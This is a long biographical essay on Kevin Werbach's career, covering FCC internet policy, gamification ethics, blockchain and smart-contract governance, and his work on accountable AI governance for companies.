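# Kevin Werbach's career, from FCC technology counsel to Wharton professor of AI governance

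## Internet policy at the FCC, Release 1.0, Supernova and the Obama transition (1991–2010)

Kevin Werbach is an American lawyer who teaches at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and chairs its Department of Legal Studies and Business Ethics. He has written about telecommunications, game design in business, blockchain and, increasingly, how companies and governments should manage artificial intelligence. He began his career in internet policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, broadcast, cable and radio communications.

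According to his 2026 CV, Werbach earned a BA at Berkeley in 1991, with highest honors in both Slavic and social science, and a law degree at Harvard in 1994, where he was publishing editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. His earliest listed article, from 1994, is about the use of dictionaries in interpreting statutes. Statutory definitions were also central to his next job, much of which depended on the meaning of the word "telecommunications".

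### A service without a category

Congress created the FCC in the Communications Act of 1934 to oversee telephony and radio broadcasting, and the agency later gained authority over cable television. Each kind of company has its own rules. Telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve customers on reasonable terms and without unreasonable discrimination, and they traditionally filed their prices with regulators. State commissions regulate local telephone rates alongside the FCC. Broadcasters need a license and can face fines for indecent material.

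This worked fairly well while each service had its own wire or frequency. The internet carried voice, video and text as packets, small chunks of data that look alike to the network and that often traveled over an ordinary telephone line. A live audio stream resembled radio but used no broadcast frequency. A user could connect to computers across the street and abroad in the same session, so the division between local, interstate and international calls no longer made sense. Lawyers used analogies, which tended to decide the case. In the fight over the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law against indecent material online, opponents compared the internet to the telephone network and supporters compared it to broadcasting.

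Werbach worked on these problems as the FCC's Counsel for New Technology Policy from 1994 to 1998. He coordinated the agency's internet policy, advised its chairman and commissioners, and organized its first forum on broadband. He also helped develop the Clinton administration's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a 1997 White House policy statement to which more than a dozen federal agencies contributed. The Framework recommended that government avoid unnecessary interference with the internet. Werbach's own views are easier to find in a working paper he wrote alone.

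### Digital Tornado

In *Digital Tornado*, Werbach (1997) asked whether rules made for telephone companies, broadcasters and cable systems should apply to services on the internet, and what the FCC should do where the answer was unclear. The FCC released the paper on 27 March 1997, according to the Benton Foundation's *Ten Years Ago... Digital Tornado*, with a notice that the conclusions were the author's and not the Commission's.

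Werbach began with the internet's growth. More than sixteen million host computers were online in January 1997, over ten times the number five years earlier. A Nielsen survey found that 50.6 million adults in the United States and Canada had gone online at least once in December 1996, up from 18.7 million that spring. Werbach explained this growth as a feedback loop in which cheaper capacity makes new services possible, the services attract users, and the users' demand pays for more capacity. He named four forces behind the loop: digitization, which reduces every kind of content to the same bits; falling costs combined with the rising value of being connected; the tendency of money and talented people to follow each other into a promising industry; and competition.

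Werbach argued that regulators should plan for a network that would soon be much larger than the one in front of them. Moore's Law, as he stated it, holds that the processing power available at a given price doubles about every eighteen months. Metcalfe's Law holds that a network's total value grows with the square of the number of connected points, so the value to each participant grows in proportion to that number. If the number of hosts doubles every year, as it roughly did, then over three years the cost of a given amount of computing falls to a quarter, the value of a connection rises eightfold, and the ratio of cost to value falls to one thirty-second. This figure is only illustrative, because Metcalfe's Law makes the generous assumption that every possible link is equally valuable. Werbach also called the growth in value "exponential", although a square law alone does not produce exponential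 growth. His policy point depends only on the direction of these changes.

In Computer II, a proceeding that began in the 1970s, the FCC separated "basic" from "enhanced" services. A basic service moved a customer's information from one place to another without altering it, and the FCC regulated its seller as a carrier. An enhanced service added computer processing that changed the information, stored it or let the customer interact with it. Companies selling enhanced services used the telephone network but were not regulated as carriers. Congress wrote a similar distinction, between "telecommunications" and "information" services, into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act defined telecommunications as the transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without change in its form or content.

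Email seems to fit that definition, since the sender picks the recipient and the words, and the words arrive as written. Werbach thought Congress could not have meant to turn every company that handles email into a local telephone company, though he warned that "the language of the statute cannot be ignored." He classed internet service providers as enhanced services because, besides carrying data, they checked passwords, stored mail, hosted web pages and looked up addresses.

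That status also had disadvantages for providers. The 1996 Act obliged incumbent telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, but only to those that were telecommunications carriers. An internet provider that wanted the same terms had to become a carrier and take on a carrier's duties, or work with an existing carrier. Internet providers stood to gain, however, from universal service, the system of subsidies that keeps telephone service affordable. A federal-state board had recommended that they pay nothing into the fund but be able to draw on it when they connected schools and libraries. Werbach noted that this might distort competition but did not settle the question.

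The most heated dispute was over whether internet providers should pay the per-minute charges that long-distance companies had paid since the 1980s to use local telephone networks. The FCC treated internet providers as ordinary business customers, who paid nothing per minute for the calls they received. Since internet providers did little but receive calls, they could offer unlimited access for about $20 a month. In 1987 the FCC had proposed ending this treatment for all enhanced services, but it backed down after intense opposition to what became known as the "modem tax."

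Local telephone companies now pressed the case again. They had designed their switches for voice calls of three to five minutes, with four to eight customers sharing each path. Where eight customers shared a path, no more calls could go through once one in eight was online. Internet providers replied with a study that their own coalition had commissioned. It estimated that telephone companies had earned about $1.4 billion in 1995 from second lines that households used to go online, far more than the companies' own estimate of what upgrades would cost.

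Werbach saw no sense in extending the existing access charges to a new industry, because they were well above cost. He granted that the economic case for charging by use seemed compelling at first sight, since heavy users impose costs that others end up paying. But he worried that a telephone company that earned money by the minute might keep buying voice switches, when the lasting remedy was to take data off the voice network altogether. He did not rule out a new charge that reflected actual costs, and he suggested that regulators could tie one to a commitment to build data networks within a set time.

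Internet telephony raised the same issue on a smaller scale. In March 1996 a trade association of long-distance carriers asked the FCC to regulate the makers of software for voice calls over the internet as common carriers. Its members had to recover access charges of roughly six cents a minute, which users of the software didn't pay. Perhaps 60,000 people a week then used the software, and the sound was poor. Werbach compared the software to a telephone handset or a fax machine, which helps people communicate but carries nothing itself. He would not base his argument against regulation on sound quality, because mobile phones also sounded worse than landlines and were still regulated. If long-distance companies were paying too much, he argued, regulators should lower the access charges.

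The recommendations generalize from that answer. Regulators should first identify the services that plainly fall outside the old rules, so that companies know where they stand, and should presume that new internet services do not inherit old obligations. Where an unregulated newcomer competes with a regulated incumbent, they should relax the incumbent's rules if competition is strong enough to restrain it. Above all, they should open communications markets to competition. Werbach still saw a role for government. He wrote that some shared resources might need central coordination, and that if the federal government stayed silent, states and other countries would be free to regulate excessively or inconsistently.

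US policy followed much of this. In May 1997 the FCC again declined to impose access charges on internet providers. Writing in *Wired* about the 1997 dispute over per-minute phone fees, McCullagh described the agency as the internet's "unlikely defender." In July 1999 another lawyer in Werbach's old office called the approach "unregulation" in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999). On internet telephony the result was mixed. In 2004 the FCC held that a free computer-to-computer calling service was not telecommunications, but over the next two years it required services that connect to ordinary telephone numbers to support emergency calls and contribute to universal service. The status of internet access was never settled. The FCC placed broadband under carrier rules in 2015, removed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the 2024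 order in January 2025.

The history Werbach relied on is also disputed. He called limited government intervention a major reason for the internet's rapid growth in the United States. The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) instead credits aggressive public policy that kept the dominant network owners from abusing their market power. *Digital Tornado* itself contains support for that view. Internet providers flourished on cheap local calls whose prices state regulators had set, and an FCC rule shielded them from access charges. The regional telephone companies also had to offer rival services comparable connections to their networks. The government left internet companies alone but regulated the telephone companies whose networks they depended on quite heavily, so non-intervention describes only part of its policy in the 1990s.

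### Release 1.0 and Supernova

In 1998 Werbach left the FCC for EDventure Holdings, the technology analyst Esther Dyson's company, where he edited her monthly report *Release 1.0* until 2002 and helped organize PC Forum, the company's annual industry conference. His readers were now executives and investors, but some subjects carried over from the FCC; the June 1998 issue was called "How to Price a Bit." He wrote about syndication, the sale of the same content or service through many websites at once, in 1999 and developed the idea the next year for *Harvard Business Review*. Decentralization was another recurring theme, with two issues on peer-to-peer computing, in which users' machines exchange data directly, at the end of 2000 and one on sharing the radio spectrum in November 2001.

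Werbach founded a consulting firm, Supernova Group, in 2002. He ran the Supernova conference from that year until 2010, continuing after he joined the Wharton faculty in 2004. The conference brought executives together to discuss what networks meant for business, technology and public policy. In an October 2002 article for CNet News, he called decentralization technology's "big challenge."

### Layers and airwaves

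In his early scholarship, Werbach proposed two ideas to replace the categories he had found inadequate in *Digital Tornado*. *A Layered Model for Internet Policy* (Werbach, 2002) proposed organizing communications law by network layer instead of by industry. The bottom layer is the physical wires and radio links. The next is a logical layer of protocols and addresses that directs the data, followed by the applications and services that people use, such as email or internet telephony, and finally the content.

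Under the old system, a video might face different rules depending on whether it arrived by cable or telephone line. In a layered system, regulators would instead identify the layer of the network where a problem lies. Control of the only wire into a house is a physical-layer problem and may call for rules on the wire's owner, while an objectionable film is a content problem whichever wire carries it. Werbach also wanted regulators to focus less on prices and more on the interfaces between layers, so that the owner of one layer could not shut out competitors in the next.

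Others took up the idea. In *The Layers Principle*, Lawrence Solum and Minn Chung argued that law should respect the separation between layers that engineers had built into the internet. The telephone company MCI drafted legislation along similar lines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute criticized the model in *MCI's Layered Approach* but conceded that it was "a seductive analytical tool" and an improvement on the incoherence of existing law.

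The law professor Christopher Yoo raised a serious objection in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*. Engineers keep changing how functions are divided between layers, and Wi-Fi routers, wireless broadband and security systems inside the network all complicate that division. Every architecture makes some things easier and others harder, so a statute that required one would also lock in its limitations. The objection weakens Werbach's rule about interfaces more than it weakens the use of layers to diagnose problems, because a regulator who must keep an interface open first has to identify it, and a network owner could move it.

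The other idea concerned radio. Governments had long given each user an exclusive license to a band of frequencies, on the theory that two transmitters on the same frequency would drown each other out. Ronald Coase criticized this system in 1959, and economists in his tradition wanted to replace administrative licensing with tradable property rights. In *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, Yochai Benkler called the debate between licensing and property rights a "sub-debate." Newer equipment had made it possible to choose between control by identifiable owners and coordination among the users themselves.

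Werbach took this further in "Supercommons," a 2004 article in the *Texas Law Review*. He argued that interference is a receiver's failure to pick out the intended signal, not damage that one signal does to another, so a better receiver may succeed where an older one failed. On this view, treating frequencies as parcels of land mistakes a limit of equipment for a limit of nature. He proposed letting anyone transmit, with liability for those who unreasonably disrupt others. Wi-Fi, which works in bands that need no individual license, was an obvious reason to think this could work.

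Supporters of property rights answer that an open resource gets overused because nobody has to pay for the congestion they cause, and that no price shows which use is worth most. Werbach himself had described network congestion as a tragedy of the commons in 1997. His reply depends on devices getting better at avoiding interference faster than people add new ones. That is plausible for a router whose signal barely leaves the house, but much less so for transmitters that cover a city. The US has kept both systems, auctioning exclusive licenses for mobile networks and setting aside other bands for unlicensed use.

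### The Obama transition

Werbach advised Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign on technology policy, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Obama transition team recruits prof* (2008). After the election, on 14 November, the Obama-Biden Transition Team (2008) announced the leaders of its agency reviews, which were to inform the new administration's decisions on policy, budgets and staff. CBS News' *Obama Names FCC Transition Team* identified the leaders of the FCC review as Werbach and Susan Crawford, a professor of internet law at the University of Michigan.

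Both favored legal rules for network neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not discriminate among the content and services its customers use. This displeased free-market critics to varying degrees. Reason's *Obama FCC Watch* placed Werbach in the "open-commons wing" of spectrum reform and disagreed with him. But it also called him "a sharp thinker with an appreciation for markets" and preferred him to the FCC's most eager regulators.

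It is unclear how much power the two professors had. They reported to Tom Wheeler, a major Obama fundraiser who had led the main cable and wireless trade associations and would chair the FCC from 2013. According to Nextgov's *Key tech players aid Obama transition behind the scenes* (2008), one industry source found it hard to believe that the professors would choose the next chairman, and AT&T and Verizon were relying on well-connected executives to reach Obama's aides. In *Remarks made to the FCC/Obama Transition Team* (2008), the media activist Mitchell described a conference call with Werbach in December 2008 that about 25 activists and policy specialists joined.

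Werbach could not speak to the press during the review, which ended in January 2009. Soon afterward, in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *New Rules for a New Age*, he said the FCC under its outgoing chairman, Kevin Martin, was "really devastated," with a demoralized staff and a heavily politicized way of working. People inside and outside the government had complained to the team that the agency was unfair, inconsistent and opaque. This was an incoming administration's view of its opponents' appointee, so it may not be impartial.

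In the same interview he revised the advice of *Digital Tornado*. He still thought the FCC had been right in the 1990s not to apply old rules to new services. But the agency had since classified broadband access as an information service, which left the new networks in what he called a "total regulatory gray area." He now wanted rules ensuring open access so that other networks, devices and services could connect freely.

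Werbach's position changed less than it seems to have. His earlier case for regulatory restraint had rested on competition. In 1997, some 3,000 internet providers competed over telephone lines that the FCC and the states regulated. With broadband, the company that sold internet access usually owned the line too, so a classification that had once freed independent providers from regulation now freed the owners of the lines. Most households had few broadband companies to choose from.

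In 2009 Werbach advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, on the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program, which distributed economic stimulus money for broadband. He also worked part-time for the FCC in 2009 and 2010, providing legal and policy analysis for its broadband and internet initiatives.

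## Wharton, gamification and blockchain (2004–2026)

Werbach joined Wharton in 2004 as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2018, according to his 2026 CV. Since 2021 he has been the Liem Sioe Liong/First Pacific Company Professor and head of the Department of Legal Studies and Business Ethics. He spent the 2022–23 academic year as a visiting professor at Yale Law School.

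The faculty in Werbach's law department at Wharton publish in law reviews, but most of their students will go on to manage, finance or advise companies rather than practice law. Those students need to know how the law constrains a business and what a business owes people beyond its legal duties. Werbach has taught introductory law, internet law and a course called Responsibility in Business, and from 2020 to 2024 he headed the department's teaching in the core MBA program. He also built courses on new technologies, including digital game design, blockchain and, from 2016, big data and AI.

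### A method for gamification

Gamification is the use of game design methods outside games, such as in work, marketing or education. The term caught on around 2010. In 2012 Werbach and Dan Hunter, another law professor, published *For the Win*, a guide for managers.

Their method has six steps. A company first defines its business objective, then lists the specific things it wants people to do. Next it works out who those people are and what motivates them. It then designs activity cycles, in which feedback on one action prompts the next and the challenges grow as the player improves. The fifth step is to ask whether anyone would find this fun. The company chooses its tools, such as points, badges and leaderboards, last, though many companies were tempted to start with them.

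LiveOps, a call-center company, is one of the book's examples. *More than Just a Game* (Kim and Werbach, 2016) describes how some 20,000 independent agents answered customers' calls for the company from home. LiveOps wanted to train agents quickly and have them serve customers well, so it gave them points and badges, not money, for each online training module they finished and more points for their performance on calls. Agents working at home had no colleagues to measure themselves against, but leaderboards let them see how the others were doing, which gave them a reason to go back and earn more.

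The company that sold LiveOps the software reported that new agents were ready much sooner, performed better and left customers more satisfied. It had a commercial interest in publicizing good results, and Kim and Werbach noted that researchers had run few controlled experiments on gamification.

Psychologists offer two explanations of why a gamified system might work. Behaviorists say people learn to repeat whatever brings a reward, without thinking much about it. According to self-determination theory, people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others, and a good game can satisfy all three. The difference matters for ethics as well as design, because a system that trains people to respond by reflex is harder to defend than one that gives them something they value.

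Werbach has taught gamification on Coursera, an online course platform, since 2012. A Federalist Society biography from 2020 or later lists nearly half a million enrollments in his course, up from the 220,000 registrations in an older Knowledge at Wharton profile. These figures don't show how many students finished the course.

### Exploitation, manipulation and the "electronic whip"

The game designer and critic Ian Bogost called gamification "exploitationware." He argued that companies ask for real loyalty and give counterfeit rewards in return. Werbach examined this and other objections with Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University.

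To judge whether gamification is exploitative, Kim and Werbach borrowed a test from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Under this test, a deal is fair if both parties would have agreed to the same terms in a competitive market. In Wertheimer's standard example, the master of a ship in danger agrees to pay £1,000 to the only vessel close enough to help. Both sides consent, but the deal is unfair because competition among rescuers would have made the price much lower. Tracking runs with the Nike+ app easily passes the test because there are plenty of other running apps.

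Employers can try the same defense, that a worker who dislikes the points can find another job. Kim and Werbach did not think this was always good enough, because job advertisements may not mention the games, quitting is a drastic way to avoid one, and workers may know too little about their options to choose well. In their example, Microsoft's Language Quality Game, thousands of employees checked more than half a million Windows 7 dialog boxes for errors, on top of their normal duties, and filed 6,700 bug reports. Many said they enjoyed it. Kim and Werbach called the game a dramatic success, but by their reasoning Microsoft still had to explain why it kept all the financial gain. They wrote that higher profits might eventually raise wages but were not guaranteed to.

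Manipulation is harder to define. On one account, it means getting people to act through a process that works only because they are unaware of it. An employer who hides a game's purpose, knowing that workers would otherwise refuse to play, clearly manipulates them. But people can also lose control when playing a game they understand. Bogost's satirical game Cow Clicker, which let players click on a virtual cow every eight hours, attracted more than 50,000 people, one of whom clicked over 100,000 times. Kim and Werbach objected when something blocks rational reflection, which they thought was most likely to be compulsion or distraction. They did not object to every reward that works without conscious reasoning, since that would condemn any teacher who motivates students with grades.

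As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating gamification as suspect if players would conclude, on reflection, that they should have spent the time on something else. This rule is too broad, because people often regret how they spent their time even when nobody manipulated them. They also advised disclosing as much as possible without ruining a legitimate activity. They admitted that this left practical questions open, and that consent means little when employees can refuse only by resigning.

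Openness doesn't help with every kind of harm, either. At Disneyland's hotels in Anaheim, California, large screens ranked housekeepers by performance. Workers called the system the "electronic whip." Some skipped bathroom breaks to keep up, and others panicked about losing their jobs. More information about the rankings would only have humiliated them further.

The last objection concerned character. In 2012 the Israeli military awarded badges to readers who shared its blog posts about a campaign against Hamas. Kim and Werbach suspected that much of the outrage over the badges was really about the campaign. Still, they thought there was something wrong with someone who saves a drowning child to score points, even though the rescue is right. They also worried that repeated play of this kind could make people indifferent to human life.

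They replied to Bogost that gamification is not wrong in itself and that each case depends on its context. This seems right, but it leaves managers with good questions and few firm answers. They acknowledged that their examples came mostly from news reports, so nobody knows how common the abuses are.

### How blockchains change trust

By 2016 Werbach was also writing about blockchain, returning to decentralization, a theme of his *Release 1.0* years. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, designed so that users need not trust any single party to maintain it. The first started running in January 2009 to support Bitcoin, a digital currency that someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto had proposed a few months earlier.

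Digital money needs a way to stop people spending the same coin twice. A bank normally does this by keeping the accounts. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete about every ten minutes to add the next batch of payments to the ledger and earn new bitcoin. The winner is effectively random, but more computing power improves a miner's odds. Anyone who wanted to rewrite the ledger would need more computing power than the rest of the network, so miners normally earn more by following the rules.

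Werbach's 2018 book, *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*, presents blockchain as a new form of trust. Trust involves accepting some vulnerability, but it lets people skip much of the checking they would otherwise need. Dragan Boscovic's 2019 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Who Can You Trust?", summarizes the book's account of how societies produce trust. People may trust each other because of reputation and shared morals. They may rely on the state to settle disputes, which Werbach calls Leviathan trust after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Or they may rely on an intermediary, as buyers and sellers rely on a credit card company. A blockchain adds a fourth arrangement, in which users trust the system as a whole without having to trust any one participant.

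Nakamoto had described Bitcoin as doing without trust. Werbach disagreed, because users still have to trust the software and the people who write it. Few can check the code, and most keep their money with an exchange or in a wallet built by a company. Users may have nobody to appeal to if thieves empty the exchange or they lose a password. Bitcoin mining was also less decentralized than Nakamoto had hoped. In a 2019 Jotwell review, Andres Guadamuz notes Werbach's point that a few very large operations had come to dominate it.

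Werbach thought blockchains needed law. In *Trust, But Verify* (Werbach, 2016), which became a law review article in 2018, he argued that a blockchain is itself a way of regulating behavior and may supplement, complement or substitute for legal enforcement. But a system cut off from the law altogether could be dangerous, since wronged users would have no remedy. He also warned governments against imposing rigid rules too early, much as he had in 1997.

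Blockchain is most plausible as a substitute for law where courts work badly. The lawyers Maxwell and Diffenthal (2016), discussing Werbach's paper, thought blockchain would probably not change the relationship between law and code in countries with robust legal systems. They expected more modest benefits there, such as cheaper registries of land and companies, and records that help regulators spot anomalies.

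### What a smart contract can replace

In *Contracts Ex Machina*, Werbach and Cornell (2017) asked whether smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically, could replace the state in enforcing agreements. Hobbes had argued that a promise to perform later is worthless unless some power can compel it, and for centuries that power was the state.

They agreed it could do part of the job. Suppose a program holds a buyer's money and releases it to the seller once a shipping database records a delivery. The buyer cannot refuse to pay, so the seller doesn't need to sue for payment. But if the wrong goods arrive, the program will pay anyway, and the buyer will want somebody to order a refund.

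Werbach and Cornell argued that contract law is mainly for deciding who owes what after a deal has gone wrong. Courts do not usually make people keep their promises. A smart contract removes one kind of dispute by making breach impossible, but people will still sign under threat, agree to something illegal or fail to foresee events. The disputes will then be about undoing a performance instead of obtaining one. Werbach and Cornell concluded that governments might have to regulate smart contracts to prevent serious harm, which would bring more public law into private agreements, the opposite of what the technology's libertarian supporters had hoped for.

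Others made much stronger claims for code. Alexander Savelyev, whom Werbach and Cornell quote, called smart contracts "a technological alternative to the whole legal system." Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright used the term *lex cryptographica* for rules that software enforces on its own. They saw danger in this as well as possibility. According to Roberts (2018) in *Fortune*, they warned that the rule of code might eventually replace the rule of law if governments failed to provide protections.

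The best argument for relying on code comes from Nakamoto. Banks can reverse payments because they have to mediate disputes, so their customers have to trust them as mediators. If a court can correct a theft on the ledger, a censor or a corrupt official can probably use the same power. This is a serious concern for dissidents and anyone who lives where judges take bribes, but the argument is stronger for simple transfers of money than for agreements about goods or services, whose quality a program can't judge. Users' aims also matter. Yeung (2019), in *Regulation by blockchain*, distinguished attempts to evade the law from uses that complement or supplement it, and courts have little reason to fight the latter.

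### Does regulation drive traders away?

Even if blockchains need law, a government might hesitate to act first for fear that trading would move to a more lenient country. Some policymakers and scholars predicted such a move, while others thought clear rules would attract traders. Feinstein and Werbach (2020) tested these predictions in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, published in the *Journal of Financial Regulation* in 2021. They matched regulatory actions from around the world with cryptocurrency trading data and looked for changes in activity after an action and for shifts between countries.

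In *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Feinstein and Werbach reported that the recent surge in regulation did not appear to have dampened trading. They also found no significant shift away from the United States, where traders complained about enforcement and uncertainty, or toward more welcoming countries. In *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2020), they concluded that capital flight should not be a first-order concern for policymakers.

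They acknowledged that a null result is weak evidence, because the data may be too noisy to show a real effect. They also noted that outright bans had affected trading in a few countries, and that US securities law had affected many initial coin offerings, in which projects raise money by selling new tokens. Trading volume is also a poor measure of where entrepreneurs start companies, which governments may care about more.

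Raphael Auer and Stijn Claessens reached a seemingly opposite conclusion the same year in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*. They found that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers responded substantially to news about regulation. News of bans and treatment under securities law did the most damage, while news of legal frameworks designed for cryptocurrencies coincided with strong gains.

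The two studies conflict more on volume than on prices. A price can fall on bad news while people keep trading in the same places, and Feinstein and Werbach were looking for traders who left. They had also identified bans and securities law as likely exceptions. But Auer and Claessens found effects on volume, which is evidence against the claim that regulation makes no difference to trading. Their finding that tailored rules were associated with gains supports Werbach's broader view that law can help these markets.

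Werbach testified to Congress about digital assets, before the Joint Economic Committee on 17 November 2021 and the Senate Agriculture Committee on 9 February 2022. In 2022 he joined an advisory committee on market risk at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency that regulates US derivatives markets. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, he published an article in *Barron's* headlined "FTX's Failure Is Proof that Crypto Regulation Works."

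### Handing decisions to code

In 2020 Werbach edited *After the Digital Tornado*, a collection of essays on networks and algorithms whose title refers to his FCC paper. His own chapter, *The Siren Song* (Werbach, 2020), compares blockchain users to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Economists call this a commitment device, a way of limiting your own future choices. People who use a blockchain accept that they cannot easily reverse a transaction, which lets strangers rely on the record but also makes it hard to intervene when something goes wrong.

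His main example was The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 and raised about $150 million. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, lets its token holders vote on proposals and uses smart contracts to carry out the results. Before the fund had financed any projects, someone exploited a flaw in its code, repeating the same request to move about a third of the money into a separate account. A built-in thirty-day delay kept the money from leaving the system. During that time, the Ethereum Foundation produced new software that changed the ledger and returned the funds.

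Most users accepted the change. A minority kept running the old ledger, on which the hacker still had the money. That ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. The dissenters asked why anyone should trust a record meant to be permanent if its leading developers could alter it. The next reversal might favor insiders. People who expect a rescue also take bigger risks, as banks did before 2008.

A 2017 case shows the drawback of their position. A user, apparently by accident, deleted code that many of the company Parity's digital wallets depended on, freezing more than $280 million. No one gained from the deletion. But Parity had close ties to the Ethereum Foundation, so another rewrite would have looked like a bailout for friends, and the money was still frozen in the summer of 2018.

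Werbach concluded that designers should decide in advance who can intervene, instead of improvising in a crisis, an approach he called governance by design. A network needs rules for ordinary transactions, a procedure for overriding them in an emergency, a procedure for changing them, and a way to choose who makes those decisions. Voting by token holders is not enough, because it gives the most power to the richest, many holders may not vote, and software that carries out the result automatically can fail like any other smart contract.

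The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta had already asked why anyone would use a blockchain if trusted people were going to make the rules anyway. Werbach replied that people can share and limit authority without abolishing it, as they do in other institutions. This is a reasonable defense of some blockchains, but it means giving up the claim that they make trusted authority unnecessary, which is what made them seem revolutionary.

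DAOs have since moved in the direction he recommended. In their 2026 collection *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations*, Werbach, Micheler and Kremer report that DAOs now manage tens of billions of dollars and that most have some centralized elements. Many that meant to operate outside the law have set up conventional legal entities, such as Swiss associations or Cayman foundations, partly because courts had treated some DAOs as partnerships whose members had unlimited personal liability. Two contributors, Kelvin Low and Edmund Schuster, are still skeptical of DAOs and argue that centralization and even opacity serve useful purposes in a company.

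Werbach's chapter in that book, "Out of Control," extends the argument from DAOs to AI. He suggests that both technologies challenge the usual idea of a corporation because they could replace the humans who run it with machines. In *The Siren Song*, he had written that machine learning systems need people in the loop to catch bias and unexpected results, and that blockchains need something similar. But a smart contract is dangerous because it does exactly what its code specifies, even when everyone involved wants it to stop, while an AI system may do something nobody specified. Agreeing on the rules in advance is therefore even less likely to be enough for AI. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based registry that would make AI agents visible to the legal system, with a bond posted through a smart contract at the highest tier.

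## Accountable AI for companies (2016–2026)

Werbach started teaching about AI in 2016, two years before his blockchain book came out. His course, "Big Data, Big Responsibilities," was one of the first at a business school on the law and ethics of AI, according to the description of his podcast, *The Road to Accountable AI*. An older Wharton course description lists errors, discrimination, privacy, liability, job losses, manipulation, misinformation and copyright as topics, along with what an organization could do about each.

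Companies then used AI mostly behind the scenes, to run their operations more efficiently, as Werbach recalled in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?* (2025). ChatGPT made AI a public and political subject in late 2022. Researchers already knew in 2016 that AI systems could be biased, and by 2025 they were comparing ways to test for bias and arguing about what counts as fair.

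He started a newsletter, also called *The Road to Accountable AI*, and launched the podcast on 18 April 2024. That year he also became academic director of Strategies for Accountable AI, an eight-week online program for executives. In January 2025 Wharton opened the Accountable AI Lab under his direction. Rory Van Loo, a law professor who had helped set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, later joined him as co-lead. By the fall of 2026 Werbach was also vice dean of Wharton's MBA program for executives, and his course was called "Accountable AI," according to the Wharton School's *Kevin Werbach* page.

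### Why "accountable"

On the first day of Responsibility in Business, a required MBA course, Werbach asks students what responsibility means, and the discussion usually arrives at accountability. In his essay *What is Accountable AI?*, he defines accountability in three parts: people have obligations to others, someone can evaluate whether they have met them, and failure may have consequences. He uses "accountable AI" to mean the practices and rules that make organizations answerable in this way for the AI systems they build or use.

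Werbach explained why he preferred the term "accountable AI" in The Inquirer's *AI tools come with risks. This Wharton professor is teaching 'accountable AI.'* (2024). He said that talk of AI ethics tends to produce statements of principle. He thought "responsible AI" comes closer but doesn't necessarily get a company to decide whose job it is to act. He considered compliance alone too rigid because lawmakers can't anticipate every use. He also liked the link with accounting, which suggests that a company should measure what its systems do.

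The consequences in Werbach's definition can come from a regulator, a supervisor or "a voice in the back of your head." The definition is broad enough to include useful things companies do voluntarily. It also lets a company call itself accountable when nobody outside can hold it to anything, and he admits that many have claimed to be ethical or responsible without any real commitment.

### The business case

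Werbach gives companies five reasons to practice accountable AI. The first is that it is right, and he offers no data for it because he thinks nobody should wait for data before deciding not to abuse people's personal information. He uses surveys to support the other four, which are risk, trust, commercial benefit and regulation.

On risk, he cites a 2022 survey by DataRobot, a company that sells AI software. More than a third of respondents said their firms had already experienced incidents involving AI bias. Of those, 62% said their firms had lost revenue, 61% customers and 43% employees. On trust, the Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

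The commercial argument is that worries about AI delay projects, so a company that addresses them early can move faster. In a 2023 Algomarketing survey of marketing leaders, three quarters said they had delayed projects over ethical concerns. Werbach cites a 2023 KPMG survey in which 84% of respondents expected the law to require independent audits of AI models within four years, but only 18% thought they had the expertise to do such audits themselves. KPMG sells audits and advice, so it had an interest in that result.

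These figures show that managers are worried, but not that companies with governance programs have fewer incidents or earn more than those without, which the commercial argument depends on. Company filings have the same limitation, because a company can warn its shareholders about a risk without doing anything to reduce it. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges found that 18% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a risk factor in their 2023 annual reports. By early 2025 a study put the share of large US companies discussing AI risks at 60%, according to Wharton Executive Education's *The Business Case for Proactive AI Governance* (2025), which takes this as a sign that companies are becoming more accountable.

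In Wharton Executive Education's *Accountable AI* (2024), Werbach points out that existing law already covers much of what companies do with AI. Medical privacy law, for example, partly governs whether a hospital can train a model on patient records. In another case, a company that hired English tutors for people in China used an algorithm that rejected applicants over 55, and the authorities penalized the company even though it blamed the algorithm.

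He also tells a joke about two campers who hear a bear. One puts on running shoes. The other says nobody can outrun a bear, and the first answers that he only has to outrun his friend. Werbach says companies need to stay out of the bottom quartile on AI accountability, because regulators will go after the companies there first. This is probably good advice about enforcement, but it sets a low standard. If most companies do very little, a company can stay out of the bottom quartile by doing slightly more.

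### A drugstore with facial recognition

Werbach cites the drugstore chain Rite Aid as an example of existing law being applied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, banned the company from using facial recognition for five years and made it destroy data because of how it had used the technology to catch shoplifters. Another chain might want to buy a system that compares shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected thieves and alerts staff to a match.

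The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *From Oversight to Advantage* advises companies to begin by listing every AI system in the business, including tools that employees have adopted unofficially. A company can then follow a published framework, such as the voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Under NIST's framework, organizations map, measure and manage their risks, with someone in charge of the whole process.

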